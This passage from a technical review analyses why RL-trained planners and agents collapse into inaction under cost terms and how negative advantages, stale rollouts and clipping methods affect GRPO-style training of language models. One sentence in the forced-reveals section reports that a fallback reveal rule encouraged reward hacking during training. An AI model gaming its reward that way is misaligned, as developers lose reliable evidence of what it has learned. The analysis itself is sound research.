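Among rollouts with negative advantages, the extra terms counteract collapse. Jazbec and colleagues divide each rollout's loss by its number of passes, which turns 1 − Kp into 1/K − p. In the four-rollout group, the push becomes −0.30 when the failure comes at pass 2 and +0.29 when it comes at pass 12, compared with −0.68 and +2.62 under dUltra's sum. Dividing therefore removes most of the extra weight of slow failures, which should speed the planner up again. Long rollouts could still make training erratic, since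 a few of them can dominate a batch.

#### Forced reveals and limits on passes

The outcome would be different if the software always revealed at least one token per pass. A planner with p = 0 would then finish a 256-token answer in 256 passes, and its text would be about as good as the language model can write. On maths the penalty for those passes would be 5.12 points, which is still too much. On code it would be only 0.51 points, compared with 0.05 for a planner that takes 25 passes. The slower planner would make up the difference if the share of its programs that pass their tests were about 15 percentage points higher, or less if its teacher score also rose. Never choosing to reveal a token could then be close to a good strategy, because the fallback rule would reveal the tokens instead. Jazbec and colleagues use such a rule only at test time, because it encouraged reward hacking in training.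 The extreme step counts in dUltra's failed run suggest that it had no such rule.

A limit on the number of passes is more likely. If the limit were 256, the average rollout would need more passes than that once p fell below about 0.04, and at p = 0.01 almost none would finish. Every rollout would then lose the same 5.12 points for its steps and get no reward for correctness. The speed term would drop out of the advantages, because subtracting the group's mean removes whatever all the rollouts share. If the teacher's scores were also equal, every advantage would be zero and the planner would stop learning.

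This loss of contrast explains well why a planner would stay collapsed. Without a limit, waiting times vary more as p falls and the correction grows stronger, but a limit makes the correction disappear when p is too low. The loss of contrast does not explain why p would keep falling from 0.04 towards zero. That would take noise, an artefact in the scoring of unfinished text, or the momentum that AdamW carries over from earlier updates.

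Jazbec and colleagues also cut off long rollouts, but their planners quickly learned to finish. They trained these planners from scratch, and a planner that reveals many tokens from the start produces some finished rollouts to compare with the unfinished ones. A limit on passes is therefore harmless as long as some rollouts in a group finish within it.

#### Shared weights and a changing language model

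The planner applies the same weights to every token, so learning not to act at one token can make it less likely to act at others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in game-like environments where some actions work only in certain places. An agent in a corridor learns that "descend" does nothing there. Because the network represents the corridor and the staircase in similar ways, the agent also becomes less likely to descend when it first reaches the stairs. The paper proves that the action's probability at the stairs shrinks exponentially as updates against it accumulate, provided the action is worse than the alternatives in every situation visited so far and the representations overlap. In the trained networks, the correlation between the representations was 0.4 to 0.8.

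In dUltra, the hard tokens might be the digits of a calculation, which go wrong when the planner reveals them together. Lowering their scores could also lower the scores of easy words. The theorem does not apply, because revealing some token is the right choice at nearly every pass, and reveals that lead to good answers raise the scores again. Zabounidis and colleagues also show that an entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, keeps the probability from shrinking to zero. dUltra was trained without this bonus, so it did not have that protection.

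The language model was being trained at the same time, with the same negative advantages as the planner. If these lowered the probability of good words as well as bad ones, the model's predictions would have become less reliable. Revealing several tokens at once would then have failed more often, pushing the planner towards waiting. Advantage clipping would prevent this problem as well as a fault in the planner's own updates, so the two are hard to distinguish.

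The planner's input may have contributed. When Jazbec and colleagues replaced their small confidence-based planner with a 300-million-parameter one that reads LLaDA's hidden representations, as dUltra's does, training became less stable and the results were worse. The language model was fixed in that experiment, so joint training cannot be the only source of instability. But they do not describe the planner collapsing to inaction.

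### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most plausible account seems to be fast failures followed by a limit on passes. It explains the initial direction, the benefit of clipping and the lack of recovery, but it depends on a limit that does not appear in the published algorithm. Chen and colleagues' explanation about cautious rollouts is less convincing, because the penalties it relies on raise p on average. Each of the following changes to the unclipped run would test one cause.

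| Change | Result that would support the cause |
|---|---|
| Set negative advantages to zero only for rollouts faster than the group's average, then only for slower ones | Fast failures are the cause if the first change prevents the collapse; penalties on cautious rollouts are the cause if the second does |
| Remove the teacher term | The planner slows down less or settles at a useful speed |
| Sample 48 rollouts per question and repeat with several seeds | Collapse becomes rarer with larger groups, or some runs with 12 rollouts end by revealing everything |
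| Divide each rollout's loss by its number of passes | Training becomes steadier, which would implicate the weight of long rollouts |
| Start with p near 0.001, with and without a limit on passes | The planner recovers only without the limit |
| Train the planner and keep the language model fixed | The collapse disappears, which would implicate joint training |

Training only the language model would be a useful counterpart to the last test. *dVLA-RL* (2026) does something similar for robot-control models that generate actions by unmasking tokens. It leaves the unmasking decisions out of the gradient because it says including them causes "severe optimization pathologies". One reason it gives is that the probabilities of these decisions hardly change between sampling and updating, so their contribution is negligible. This is nearly the opposite of poor rollouts dominating the gradient, so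 the two systems may not have the same fault.

The logs of the failed run may already contain some of the evidence. If they record each rollout's number of passes and whether it was correct, they would show whether failures were faster than successes when p began to fall, and whether step counts later levelled off at a fixed limit.

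## Which other agents have stopped doing the task under a cost term?

dUltra's planner stopped acting under a penalty that grew while it waited. In most other reported cases, the cost term penalizes moving, sending a message or calling a tool, so an agent that does nothing pays nothing. Such an agent may stop because no policy earns more under the reward, which makes inaction the true optimum. It may stop because acting only pays for a more skilled agent, which makes inaction a local optimum early in training. Or it may stop although acting already earns more, which is a failure of the optimizer, the procedure that turns rewards into updates.

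### The break-even point

Suppose each attempt carries a penalty of c and succeeds with probability q for a reward of R, while doing nothing earns 0. An attempt earns qR − c on average, so doing nothing is better whenever q is below c/R. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 1, that threshold is 10%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time earns an average of 8 points per attempt, but an agent early in training that succeeds 1% of the time loses 0.9.

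The agent has to learn both whether to try and how to succeed. Suppose it tries with probability p, succeeds with probability q when it tries, gains R for each success and loses c for each attempt. Its average reward is then p × (qR − c). The gradient for the logit of p is p(1 − p)(qR − c), which is negative below the break-even point, where qR is less than c. The gradient for the logit of q is p × R × q(1 − q), which is always positive. Both gradients contain the factor p, so an agent that rarely tries hardly improves, because it rarely sees a success, and one that never tries learns nothing.

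The outcome depends on whether q reaches 10% before p gets too small. The table follows the average updates for an agent that starts by trying half the time, with the same learning rate for both logits.

| Success rate at the start | Lowest probability of trying |
|---|---|
| 5% | 45% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.25% |

Even the last agent would recover in theory, because its gradient never quite reaches zero, but training would probably end long before it did. When p is 0.25%, about 97% of groups of 12 rollouts contain no attempt. Every reward in such a group is 0, so GRPO gets no learning signal from it.

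### When inaction is the best policy

*Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem* (2021) gives an example in which inaction is exactly optimal. Two agents decide at each step whether to share information, which adds a cost. The paper uses dynamic programming to find the strategy with the lowest expected total cost, including communication.

| Price of communicating | Best strategy | Never communicate | Always communicate |
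|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.86 | 120.42 | 105.86 |
| 2 | 111.05 | 120.42 | 126.37 |
| 4 | 116.24 | 120.42 | 146.89 |
| 8 | 120.42 | 120.42 | 187.96 |

When the communication penalty is 8, no strategy beats silence. At 2 or 4, selective communication does better than silence, which does better than constant communication. A learner that starts by communicating at every step could therefore improve by going silent and never find the selective strategy. Silent agents behave the same way at every penalty, so you can only tell whether they have failed if you know what the best strategy would earn.

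The robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) delayed its task for a similar reason. It received its main reward for being at a target location at the end of an episode, and received penalties throughout that were larger while it walked. PPO discounts later rewards and penalties, so the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a penalty 300 steps away counts for only 5% of its full size. Waiting did not delay the main reward, so the discounted objective favoured it. The designers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

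### Robots that stand still

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation to walk forward. At each time step, the robot received 20 points per metre per second of forward speed, up to 0.35 metres per second, for a maximum of 7 points. Nine other terms penalized faults such as sideways movement, abrupt changes in torque, fast joint movement and slipping feet. When these penalties applied at full strength from the start of training, the robot learned to stay in place, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the penalties on joint movement.

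They solved the problem by starting with very small penalties and raising them on a fixed schedule. In terms of the break-even point, this keeps c low while q is still low. The robot learned to walk and kept walking under the full penalties, so standing still was probably only a local optimum. This is not conclusive, because walking could also be a local optimum, and the paper does not compare the two rewards.

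*Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) describes a simulated robot that learned to stand still around epoch 500 of training and later began to walk, using slightly more energy. This would be expected if standing still were a local optimum that random exploration could still escape.

Many energy penalties don't make an agent stop doing its task. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), the reward for a robot called Minitaur was the distance it ran minus 0.008 times the energy it used, and learning worked with a wide range of energy weights. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that an energy weight of 3 to 4 cut power use by more than 30% and made the robot follow speed commands slightly less accurately. Training failed above a weight of 10, which the paper attributes to an ill-defined reward.

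Agents can also learn to stand still when the reward barely penalizes it. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions to a contest in which a simulated skeleton had to walk at a requested velocity. One team found that its agents stood still because the penalty for not moving was very low. The team multiplied this penalty by eight and capped it at 12, so that standing still scored slightly below zero while moving at the right velocity still scored 10. If the cap never took effect, the original penalty was at most 1.5 points, so a motionless skeleton had been scoring at least 8.5 out of 10, and an agent that had not yet learned to walk had little to gain by trying.

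### Cars that park

The continuous mountain car is a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. The car earns 100 points at the top and loses points for energy use at every step before that. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) trained the car with advantage actor-critic, a standard policy-gradient method. It learned to reach the goal in only one run in ten, and in the other nine it stayed at the bottom of the valley.

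Parking was a local optimum. *GEP-PG* (2018) gives the penalty as 0.1 times the square of the force and describes the reward as deceptive until the car has reached the goal. With that penalty and the discount factor of 0.99 that Xiao and colleagues used, driving at full force is better than parking if the car reaches the goal within about 240 steps. Xiao and colleagues write the penalty without the factor of 0.1, which would reduce the limit to about 69 steps, but they also call parking sub-optimal.

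The study tested three kinds of additional reward, each designed so that the bonuses largely cancel out over an episode. Rewarding the car for being closer to the goal raised the success rate only to 20%, because the car sometimes has to back away to gain momentum. The other two rewarded pushing in the direction the car was already moving, which discouraged inaction. The version that compared each action with the next one reached 40%, and the version that compared it with the previous one reached 100%. Each method had only ten runs, so the 20% and 40% figures are imprecise, but a rise from one success to ten is unlikely to be luck.

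Simulated cars can stop driving for a similar reason. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) gave each car 1 point for reaching its destination and subtracted 0.75 points for each collision or departure from the road. Cars could continue after a crash and collect several penalties. A car that hits one obstacle on the way to its destination still earns 0.25 points, one that hits two scores −0.5, and a parked car that nobody hits scores 0. If a beginner averages one penalty per trip, it must reach its destination at least 75% of the time to average at least 0, the score for staying parked without being hit.

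Cornelisse and colleagues warn that cars may learn to freeze under this reward. They reason that random driving produces far more crashes than arrivals, so most advantages are negative and actions such as accelerating become less likely. By the break-even calculation, cars would freeze even if most advantages were not negative. Once the baseline has fallen to the level of a typical bad trip, an ordinary crash is no longer worse than expected, but staying parked is better than expected and gets a positive advantage.

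They suggest two remedies. One is an entropy bonus, which can keep the cars exploring until they have had enough successes. The other is to have the simulator remove a car when it crashes, without subtracting any points. The car then loses only its chance of reaching the destination, so trying to get there never scores worse than parking.

The paper doesn't report how often cars froze. Its main training run kept the penalties and included a small entropy bonus, and the cars reached their destinations 99.8% of the time in new scenarios. Only 0.14% neither arrived, crashed nor left the road, so at most that share can have frozen. The penalties therefore create a risk of freezing that enough exploration can overcome.

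### Agents that stop communicating

A message is useful only if the sender has learned to put information into it and the receiver has learned to use it. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* analyses the simplest case, in which a speaker sees one of two states and a listener has to guess which. The expected reward depends on the product of how differently the speaker signals in the two states and how differently the listener responds to the two signals. If either difference is near zero, increasing the other barely raises the reward, but both agents are still penalised for communicating. Random drift can get them past this point, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the penalty. Communication may therefore fail to develop even when it would benefit both agents.

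*Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar et al., 2021) reports this failure in neural networks. The agents tended to stop sending messages at the start of training, before they had learned to send useful ones. In one game, five agents each choose from 20 actions at each of 20 steps, and only one agent knows which action earns a point. The other four earn about 1 point each per game by guessing. If the informed agent told them the action at the first step, each would gain about 18 points. At a penalty of 0.1 per message, the penalties would total 0.4 points, so silence is far from optimal.

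To prevent the collapse, Vijay and colleagues removed the penalty in half of the training episodes and told the agents which kind of episode they were in. The agents could then learn to communicate in the episodes without the penalty and to send fewer messages in the others. With one combination of network and training method, the agents needed this change to keep communicating. In the most successful version, the informed agent sent 6.5 messages per game instead of 76, and the other agents earned 17.1 points, compared with 17.9 without a penalty.

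The remedy did not always work. In a second game, three informed agents each had a partner who needed to know which of five actions was correct. One version of these agents sent no messages, yet their partners averaged 11.97 points out of 20, with a standard deviation of 8.24. Guessing would earn 4 points. An equal mix of games scoring 20 and games scoring 4 has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 8, so the result probably combines unpenalized episodes, in which the researchers forced the agents to communicate, with penalized episodes, in which the agents stayed silent. If so, the agents had learned useful messages but did not send them when sending was penalized.

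### Fewer tool calls and skipped layers

Language models that call a search engine or run code seem likely to fail in the same way, but the evidence is weaker. A model can often answer without a tool, so q here is how much a call raises its success rate. This may be close to zero early in training, because the model writes poor queries or misreads the results. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties at this stage may produce policies that avoid tools altogether. *CARE-PO* (2026) mentions earlier reports of search agents collapsing in training and of policies that cut calls indiscriminately.

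The best-known method, OTC (Wang et al., 2025), combines correctness and the number of tool calls in one reward. According to *CARE-PO*, OTC compares each attempt with the correct attempt in the group that used the fewest calls. One lucky guess could therefore set the standard at zero calls for a question that usually needs a search.

Accounts differ on how well OTC works. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as reducing redundant calls without sacrificing correctness, while *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports a 14.2% drop in exact-match accuracy. In that comparison, OTC could make up to three calls per question and *AdaTIR*'s own method could make one. Even at face value, this drop would mean that OTC lowered the quality of answers, not that the agent stopped calling tools.

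A fall in calls does not by itself show a collapse. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trained a model to check scientific claims and added an efficiency term based on OTC's. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, while accuracy rose by 4.24 points on one test set and 5.14 on another. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), image-tool calls fell much further during training, from about 0.63 per example to between 0.10 and 0.12. The paper interprets this as the model learning to be selective. Confirming that would require the model's accuracy on the examples that need a tool.

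A network rewarded for skipping its own layers could in principle learn to skip them all. *SkipNet* (2017) trained such a network with a reward that combined the prediction error with a bonus for skipped layers. The network first learned its task by supervised training, and the supervised objective stayed in place during reinforcement learning. The network therefore began reinforcement learning well above the break-even point, so skipping a useful layer immediately made its predictions worse.

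### A model that stopped reasoning

Starting with enough skill does not help if the training updates are faulty. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to choose between reasoning at length and answering briefly. The first token of each response, called the control token, sets the mode. A correct short answer earns 1 point, a correct long answer earns 1 − γ (with γ between 0 and 1), and any wrong answer earns −1.

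Fang and colleagues trained a model with ordinary GRPO on batches of 1,024 responses. Within 120 updates, the number of long responses in a batch fell below 10, and the model was answering both easy and hard questions in the short mode.

Unlike this policy, the best policy under the reward would have used both long and short answers. If long answers are right with probability q_L and short ones with probability q_S, their average rewards are (2 − γ) × q_L − 1 and 2 × q_S − 1. Long answers therefore have the higher average when q_S/q_L is below 1 − γ/2. Before reinforcement learning, one version of the model solved 30.7% of problems from AIME, a difficult maths contest, with long answers and 8.0% with short ones. The ratio is 0.26, so long answers earned more reward for any permitted γ. On GSM8K the rates were 82.5% and 82.0%, so short answers earned more unless γ was below about 0.01.

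Fang and colleagues blame the division of each response's loss by its length, which gives the control token a weight of one divided by the number of tokens in the response. On MATH500, long responses averaged 6,209 tokens and short ones 989, so the choice to reason at length had about a sixth of the weight of the choice to answer briefly. They argue that short responses therefore dominate the updates.

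This explanation is incomplete, because unequal weights alone cannot reverse the average update for a single question. If reasoning gets more reward on that question, long responses have a positive advantage on average and short ones a negative advantage. Both push the control token towards reasoning, whatever their weights.

The direction can change if length also varies within each mode. Suppose half the answers in each mode are right, with an advantage of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If short answers have 600 tokens when right and 1,500 when wrong, and long answers have 4,000 when right and 9,000 when wrong, the short mode gets about seven times as much net credit as the long mode, even though the two are equally accurate. Length also varies between questions, and easy questions, where short answers do best, tend to have shorter responses in both modes and so have more influence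 on the control token.

To fix the collapse, Fang and colleagues gave the control token a constant weight of 1/1,000. This hardly changes its weight in a short answer of 989 tokens, but makes it about six times larger in a long answer of 6,209. The share of long responses then rose before falling as short answers became more accurate. The final model reasoned at length on every AIME problem, 52% of MATH500 and 13% of GSM8K. The reward had not changed, so the optimizer had caused the collapse.

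dUltra's collapse seems to belong in the same category, because its planner also started with a useful skill and then moved to a policy with a much lower reward. But Fang and colleagues kept the negative advantages and corrected only the weighting.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) provides further evidence that negative advantages do not inherently favour inaction. In its experiments, GRPO training with rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one moved an eight-billion-parameter model towards more reasoning. After one update, an internal measure of reasoning rose by 0.0075 with all advantages, 0.0072 with only the positive ones, and 0.0057 with only the negative ones.

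## When do negative advantages dominate the gradient, and can they be limited without being dropped?

Chen and colleagues suggest that negative advantages came to dominate the gradient in dUltra's failed run. The advantages in every group sum to zero, so the negative ones cannot outweigh the positive ones in total size, but they can still have a larger effect. They may be concentrated in one or two rollouts, they penalize good actions along with bad ones, and the log-probabilities they push down have no lower bound. When the rollouts come from an older policy, training can also keep penalizing actions that the current policy almost never takes.

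### One failure among many successes

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude, as in Mroueh's formula. For a success rate of q and no division by the standard deviation, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives an advantage of 1 − q for a success and −q for a failure. Each failure therefore outweighs each success by a factor of q/(1 − q), which is 9 at q = 0.9.

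If nine of ten rollouts succeed, the failure has an advantage of −0.9 and each success has +0.1. If the rollouts' gradients are about equally long and point in unrelated directions, the squared length of the update is on average proportional to the sum of the squared advantages. The failure contributes 0.81 to that sum and the nine successes contribute 0.09 in total, so one rollout supplies 90% of it. The failure outweighs the successes because their gradients partly cancel each other out. In general, failures supply a share q of the sum, where q is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. Negative advantages can therefore dominate a gradient, but this calculation exaggerates the effect, because right answers to the same question usually have something in common and their gradients partly line up.

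Measurements on language models fit this pattern. *Towards Better Training Signal* (Huang, Liu and Chen, 2026) plots the distribution of the number that multiplies each token's gradient during maths training. The distribution had a much heavier negative tail on questions that the model got right 70% to 100% of the time, while the long tail was positive on questions it got right less than 30% of the time.

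For dUltra, the size of the effect therefore depends on the task. On GSM8K, where about four answers in five are right, a failure weighs about four times as much as a success. On hard programming problems, most attempts may fail, in which case the rare successes would have the large advantages. Chen and colleagues do not name the task on which the planner collapsed, so this mechanism may have been strong in that run or nearly absent.

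### Blame for the whole rollout

GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) illustrates this with two answers that share their first eight tokens and differ only in the last. The shared tokens get a positive advantage in the right answer and a negative one in the wrong answer. Liu and Chen point out that this is noise, not bias. If every rollout in a group makes the same decision in the same situation, the gradient contributions for that decision cancel exactly.

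A large negative advantage can penalize harmless decisions that happen to appear in a failure. In the group of ten, suppose six of the nine right answers and the one wrong answer share a choice that doesn't affect the result. Its total weight is 6 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the update makes it less likely, even though two thirds of the successes contain it. If the wrong answer had contained the other choice, the total would have been +0.6. Such accidents average out over many groups, but they may not within a single batch, which may contain only a few failures.

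Successes spread undeserved credit in the same way that failures spread undeserved blame. The blame does more damage than the credit only when failures are rare and have large negative advantages, so it adds to the effect of concentration. dUltra is very vulnerable to this because one failure penalizes every decision in an answer, and a 256-token answer contains 256 decisions to reveal a token and many more to wait.

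### No floor under a log-probability

A probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot rise above zero. In the other direction there is no limit. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show what this does when rewards are +1 or −1 and the rollouts come from a fixed older policy, π_old. Repeating the plain update then maximizes

sum over successes of π_old × log π − sum over failures of π_old × log π.

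The first sum has a finite maximum, but the second can grow without limit as the probability of even one failed answer approaches zero. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that, without safeguards, this eventually wrecks the model.

The same asymmetry appears in a single yes-or-no choice. The log-probability of the sampled action changes with its raw score at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the action's probability, so updates shrink as rewards raise p and grow as penalties lower it. Rewarding an action that has a probability of 0.99 moves its score by 0.01 × A, while penalizing one with a probability of 0.01 moves it by 0.99 × A.

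Le Roux and colleagues note that fresh rollouts provide a safeguard because a policy rarely samples answers to which it assigns low probability. An action with probability p makes up a share p of the samples on average, so the average push from penalizing it is proportional to p(1 − p) and shrinks as p approaches zero.

The safeguard is weaker for dUltra's planner because every finished rollout contains one reveal per token, however small p has become. Penalties on these reveals keep the updates noisy, but the waits before each reveal offset these penalties on average, so the updates do not steadily push the planner towards inaction.

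### Old rollouts and repeated suppression

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so it is attractive to generate many at once and train on them for a long time. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) tested how far this can go by training models on maths problems, with 32 questions per update and eight answers per question. Its standard version of GRPO generates new answers every 4 updates. Tian, Xie and Wei raised this interval, which they call staleness, to 1,024 updates, so that one frozen policy wrote the answers to 32,768 questions in advance.

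With the ratio ρ clipped to the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed stable but levelled off at a lower accuracy. The clip removed more of the update as the policy moved away from the one that had written the answers. Widening the range to 0–5 restored the fast early progress, but accuracy then collapsed partway through training. The average ρ over tokens with negative advantages was a warning sign, because it fell sharply in the runs that collapsed and stayed close to 1 in stable runs. In the collapsed runs, the updates had made the old policy's failed choices far less likely and were still lowering their probability.

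To find the tokens responsible for the collapse, Tian and colleagues marked each token in a failed answer whose probability had fallen below one ten-thousandth of its original value. The collapse still happened when they left the marked tokens out of the update, but not when they left out the unmarked tokens that came after the first marked one.

Their explanation is that GRPO weights each token by its own ratio and ignores how likely the current policy is to reach that token. Suppose a failed answer opens with a word that the policy now almost never writes (a ratio of 0.0001) and continues with a phrase that always follows that word (a ratio of 1). GRPO penalizes the phrase at full strength, although the current policy reaches it only one ten-thousandth as often as the old one did. The paper's theorem shows that the mismatch between the two policies can become arbitrarily large while every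 later token's own ratio looks normal. It does not prove that training must collapse as a result, so the masking experiment is the better evidence.

The remedy, μ-GRPO, keeps the wide clip range and drops an entire failed answer if any of its tokens falls below the threshold of 0.0001. This removed between 0.17% and 4.03% of tokens on average, depending on the model. The table gives the average accuracy on five sets of contest problems, and the training time in hours.

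| Model | GRPO, staleness 4 | GRPO, staleness 1,024 | μ-GRPO, staleness 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6%, 22.7 h | 18.3%, 19.3 h | 22.9%, 18.6 h |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3%, 23.7 h | 41.8%, 17.9 h | 48.0%, 18.1 h |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5%, 20.5 h | 25.5%, 13.3 h | 29.7%, 12.4 h |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3%, 58.2 h | 41.2%, 23.6 h | 48.2%, 25.9 h |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1%, 61.9 h | 60.2%, 54.5 h | 68.6%, 51.3 h |

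The remedy recovers most or all of the accuracy lost to stale data. Except on DeepSeek-7B, its leads over ordinary GRPO are under a point, and on Qwen3-8B, where it saves the most time, it scores two points lower. Tian and colleagues also choose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report, which somewhat inflates every method's score. In another test, one set of processors generated answers while another trained on them. With a lag of up to 1,024 updates, μ-GRPO scored 47.7% after 17.4 hours, while GRPO, with a lag of at most 4, scored 47.9% after 22.3 hours.

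Accuracy falls if the data gets too old. With the number of updates fixed at 4,096, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 48.0% with four rounds of generation, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one.

Stale positive advantages also seem to do damage. Removing the upper clip limit of 5, which in GRPO's usual formula restrains only actions with positive advantages, lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 43.6%. When Tian and colleagues ran μ-GRPO at a staleness of 4, the rule for dropping failed answers was never triggered. The fault it corrects arises only with data much older than most training runs use.

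### The height of the baseline

The choice of baseline also affects stability when the data is old. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the plain update with an advantage of r − V, where V is a number the engineer chooses. On fresh rollouts ∇ log π averages to zero, so V has no effect on the average update. On rollouts from an older policy the average is no longer zero and points towards whatever that policy did, good or bad. Subtracting a positive V therefore moves the current policy away from the older one, and adding a positive constant to every reward moves it back towards the older one.

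Le Roux and colleagues derive the same result by splitting the loss into four parts, one of which is V times a measure of the distance between the two policies. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) states the result in terms of GRPO. Lowering the baseline below the group mean by an amount β adds a term, with strength β, that trains the policy to imitate an older version of itself.

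Arnal and colleagues prove that the update improves the policy as long as the baseline V is no higher than the expected reward. They conclude that training on fresh data can safely use both rewards and penalties, while training on old data should give more weight to rewards. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline, which is right at the upper limit for V. Because GRPO calculates this mean from only a few rollouts, it will often exceed the expected reward by chance.

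At q = 0.9, lowering the baseline V from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the advantages from +0.1 and −0.9 to +0.2 and −0.8. A failure then has four times the weight of a success instead of nine times. In a group of nine successes and one failure, the successes total 1.8 and the failure 0.8. Multiplying the negative advantages by a constant has a similar effect, and *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) describes the two methods as closely related when rewards are either right or wrong. Halving the negative advantages at V = 0.9 gives +0.1 and −0.45. Lowering V to about 0.82 instead gives the same ratio, with steps about 1.8 times as large.

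*Don't Let Gains FADE* classifies Arnal and colleagues' method as a bias towards negatives, because it describes the shift as an increase in the baseline. Arnal and colleagues' abstract supports the opposite reading, because it associates a lower baseline V with more emphasis on high rewards.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares the lower baseline with GRPO on old data. The lower baseline raised the average over seven maths benchmarks from 46.4% to 48.4%, with large gains on MATH500 (70.2% to 79.2%) and GSM8K (80.4% to 85.8%). Accuracy fell on three contest sets, most clearly on AMC23, from 63.3% to 58.8%. Chance may explain part of the drop, since those sets have only 30 or 40 problems each, but a policy that stays close to an older version also has less room to learn what that version could not do.

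### Capping the largest penalties

PPO's ratio clip stops penalizing an action with a negative advantage once the action has become 20% less likely than when it was sampled. If other updates have made the action more likely instead, the clip doesn't limit the penalty. For example, if the action's probability has risen fivefold and its advantage is −1, the product ρA is −5.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, closed this gap with dual-clip PPO. When A is negative, the objective becomes

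max(PPO's clipped value, c × A),

with c greater than 1. At c = 3, the −5 in the example becomes −3. The effect on learning is more drastic than these numbers suggest. Once the limit applies, the value no longer depends on the network's weights, so the action drops out of the update altogether.

Ye and colleagues' agent beat top professionals at one-on-one matches in the video game *Honor of Kings*, but it combined dual clipping with several other new components, so the result does not isolate the effect of dual clipping. The same problem affects *S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model to answer questions by searching repeatedly. It added a dual clip to counter instability from negative advantages, together with a higher upper clip limit and a stronger entropy bonus. When trained without the paper's extra questions, the model answered 31.7% of questions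 correctly on the Musique benchmark, compared with 25.4% for Search-R1, the earlier system it built on. The dual clip, either of the other two changes, or a new reward for finding the right documents could have produced the gain.

Liu and Chen tested the dual clip separately, on Qwen3-4B with c = 3, and found almost no benefit. Their own stricter method, ABC-GRPO, multiplies the advantage by clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) and leaves out PPO's minimum, so any action whose ratio falls outside the range contributes nothing to the gradient, whatever the sign of its advantage. The table gives the results on three sets of contest problems with 64 attempts per problem.

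| Training method | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17.3% | 61.1% |
| GRPO | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| Dual-clip PPO, c = 3 | 34.5% | 61.7% |
| GRPO with the extra limit for positive advantages only | 32.6% | 61.9% |
| GRPO with the extra limit for negative advantages only | 37.7% | 67.2% |
| ABC-GRPO | 38.3% | 70.3% |

The limit on negative advantages accounts for most of the improvement. It is also associated with more varied output. The policy's entropy settled at 0.39 under ABC-GRPO, compared with 0.036 under GRPO. Liu and Chen attribute the loss of variety to a few very large penalties. Only 0.2% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the highest ratio was about 40.

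Liu and Chen's other results make that doubtful. A dual clip at 3 would also have removed the most extreme penalties, but entropy with it was only 0.032. Raising ABC-GRPO's limit on penalties from 1.2 to 1.3 cut entropy to 0.045. So the benefit seems to come from dropping penalties just above 1.2, and the exact limit matters more than Liu and Chen acknowledge. Narrowing the range to 0.1 on each side made training crash. They tested only two small models from one family, and ABC-GRPO's lead over DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO with a higher upper clip limit, was not statistically significant.

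The method also has a drawback in principle. If an action did badly and has since become more common, ABC-GRPO ignores it until the next batch, even though this is the kind of action that training should discourage.

### Letting penalties fade

Le Roux and colleagues address the missing floor directly. Tapered off-policy REINFORCE gives a rollout with a positive reward R its full weight and multiplies a negative one by

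min(π/π_old, 1),

where the ratio compares the probabilities of the whole answer. Once a failed answer is a hundredth as likely as it was, its penalty has shrunk to a hundredth too. Because the ratio covers the whole answer, it also takes account of an opening that the policy no longer writes, which GRPO's token-by-token ratios miss.

On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, accuracy under the plain update fell substantially as the data grew older, and PPO stopped improving. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, did better than both but stayed well below the tapered method.

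The method may work less well on long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% less likely, the ratio for the whole answer is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. The penalty then practically vanishes, and the method learns only from successes. The method also gives old successes their full weight, however unlikely they have become. That speeds up learning, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward.

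Huang and colleagues' method has the name Advantage Clipped Policy Optimization (ACPO), but it differs from dUltra's rule. It clips the product of ratio and advantage, on both sides:

clip(ρA, −α, α).

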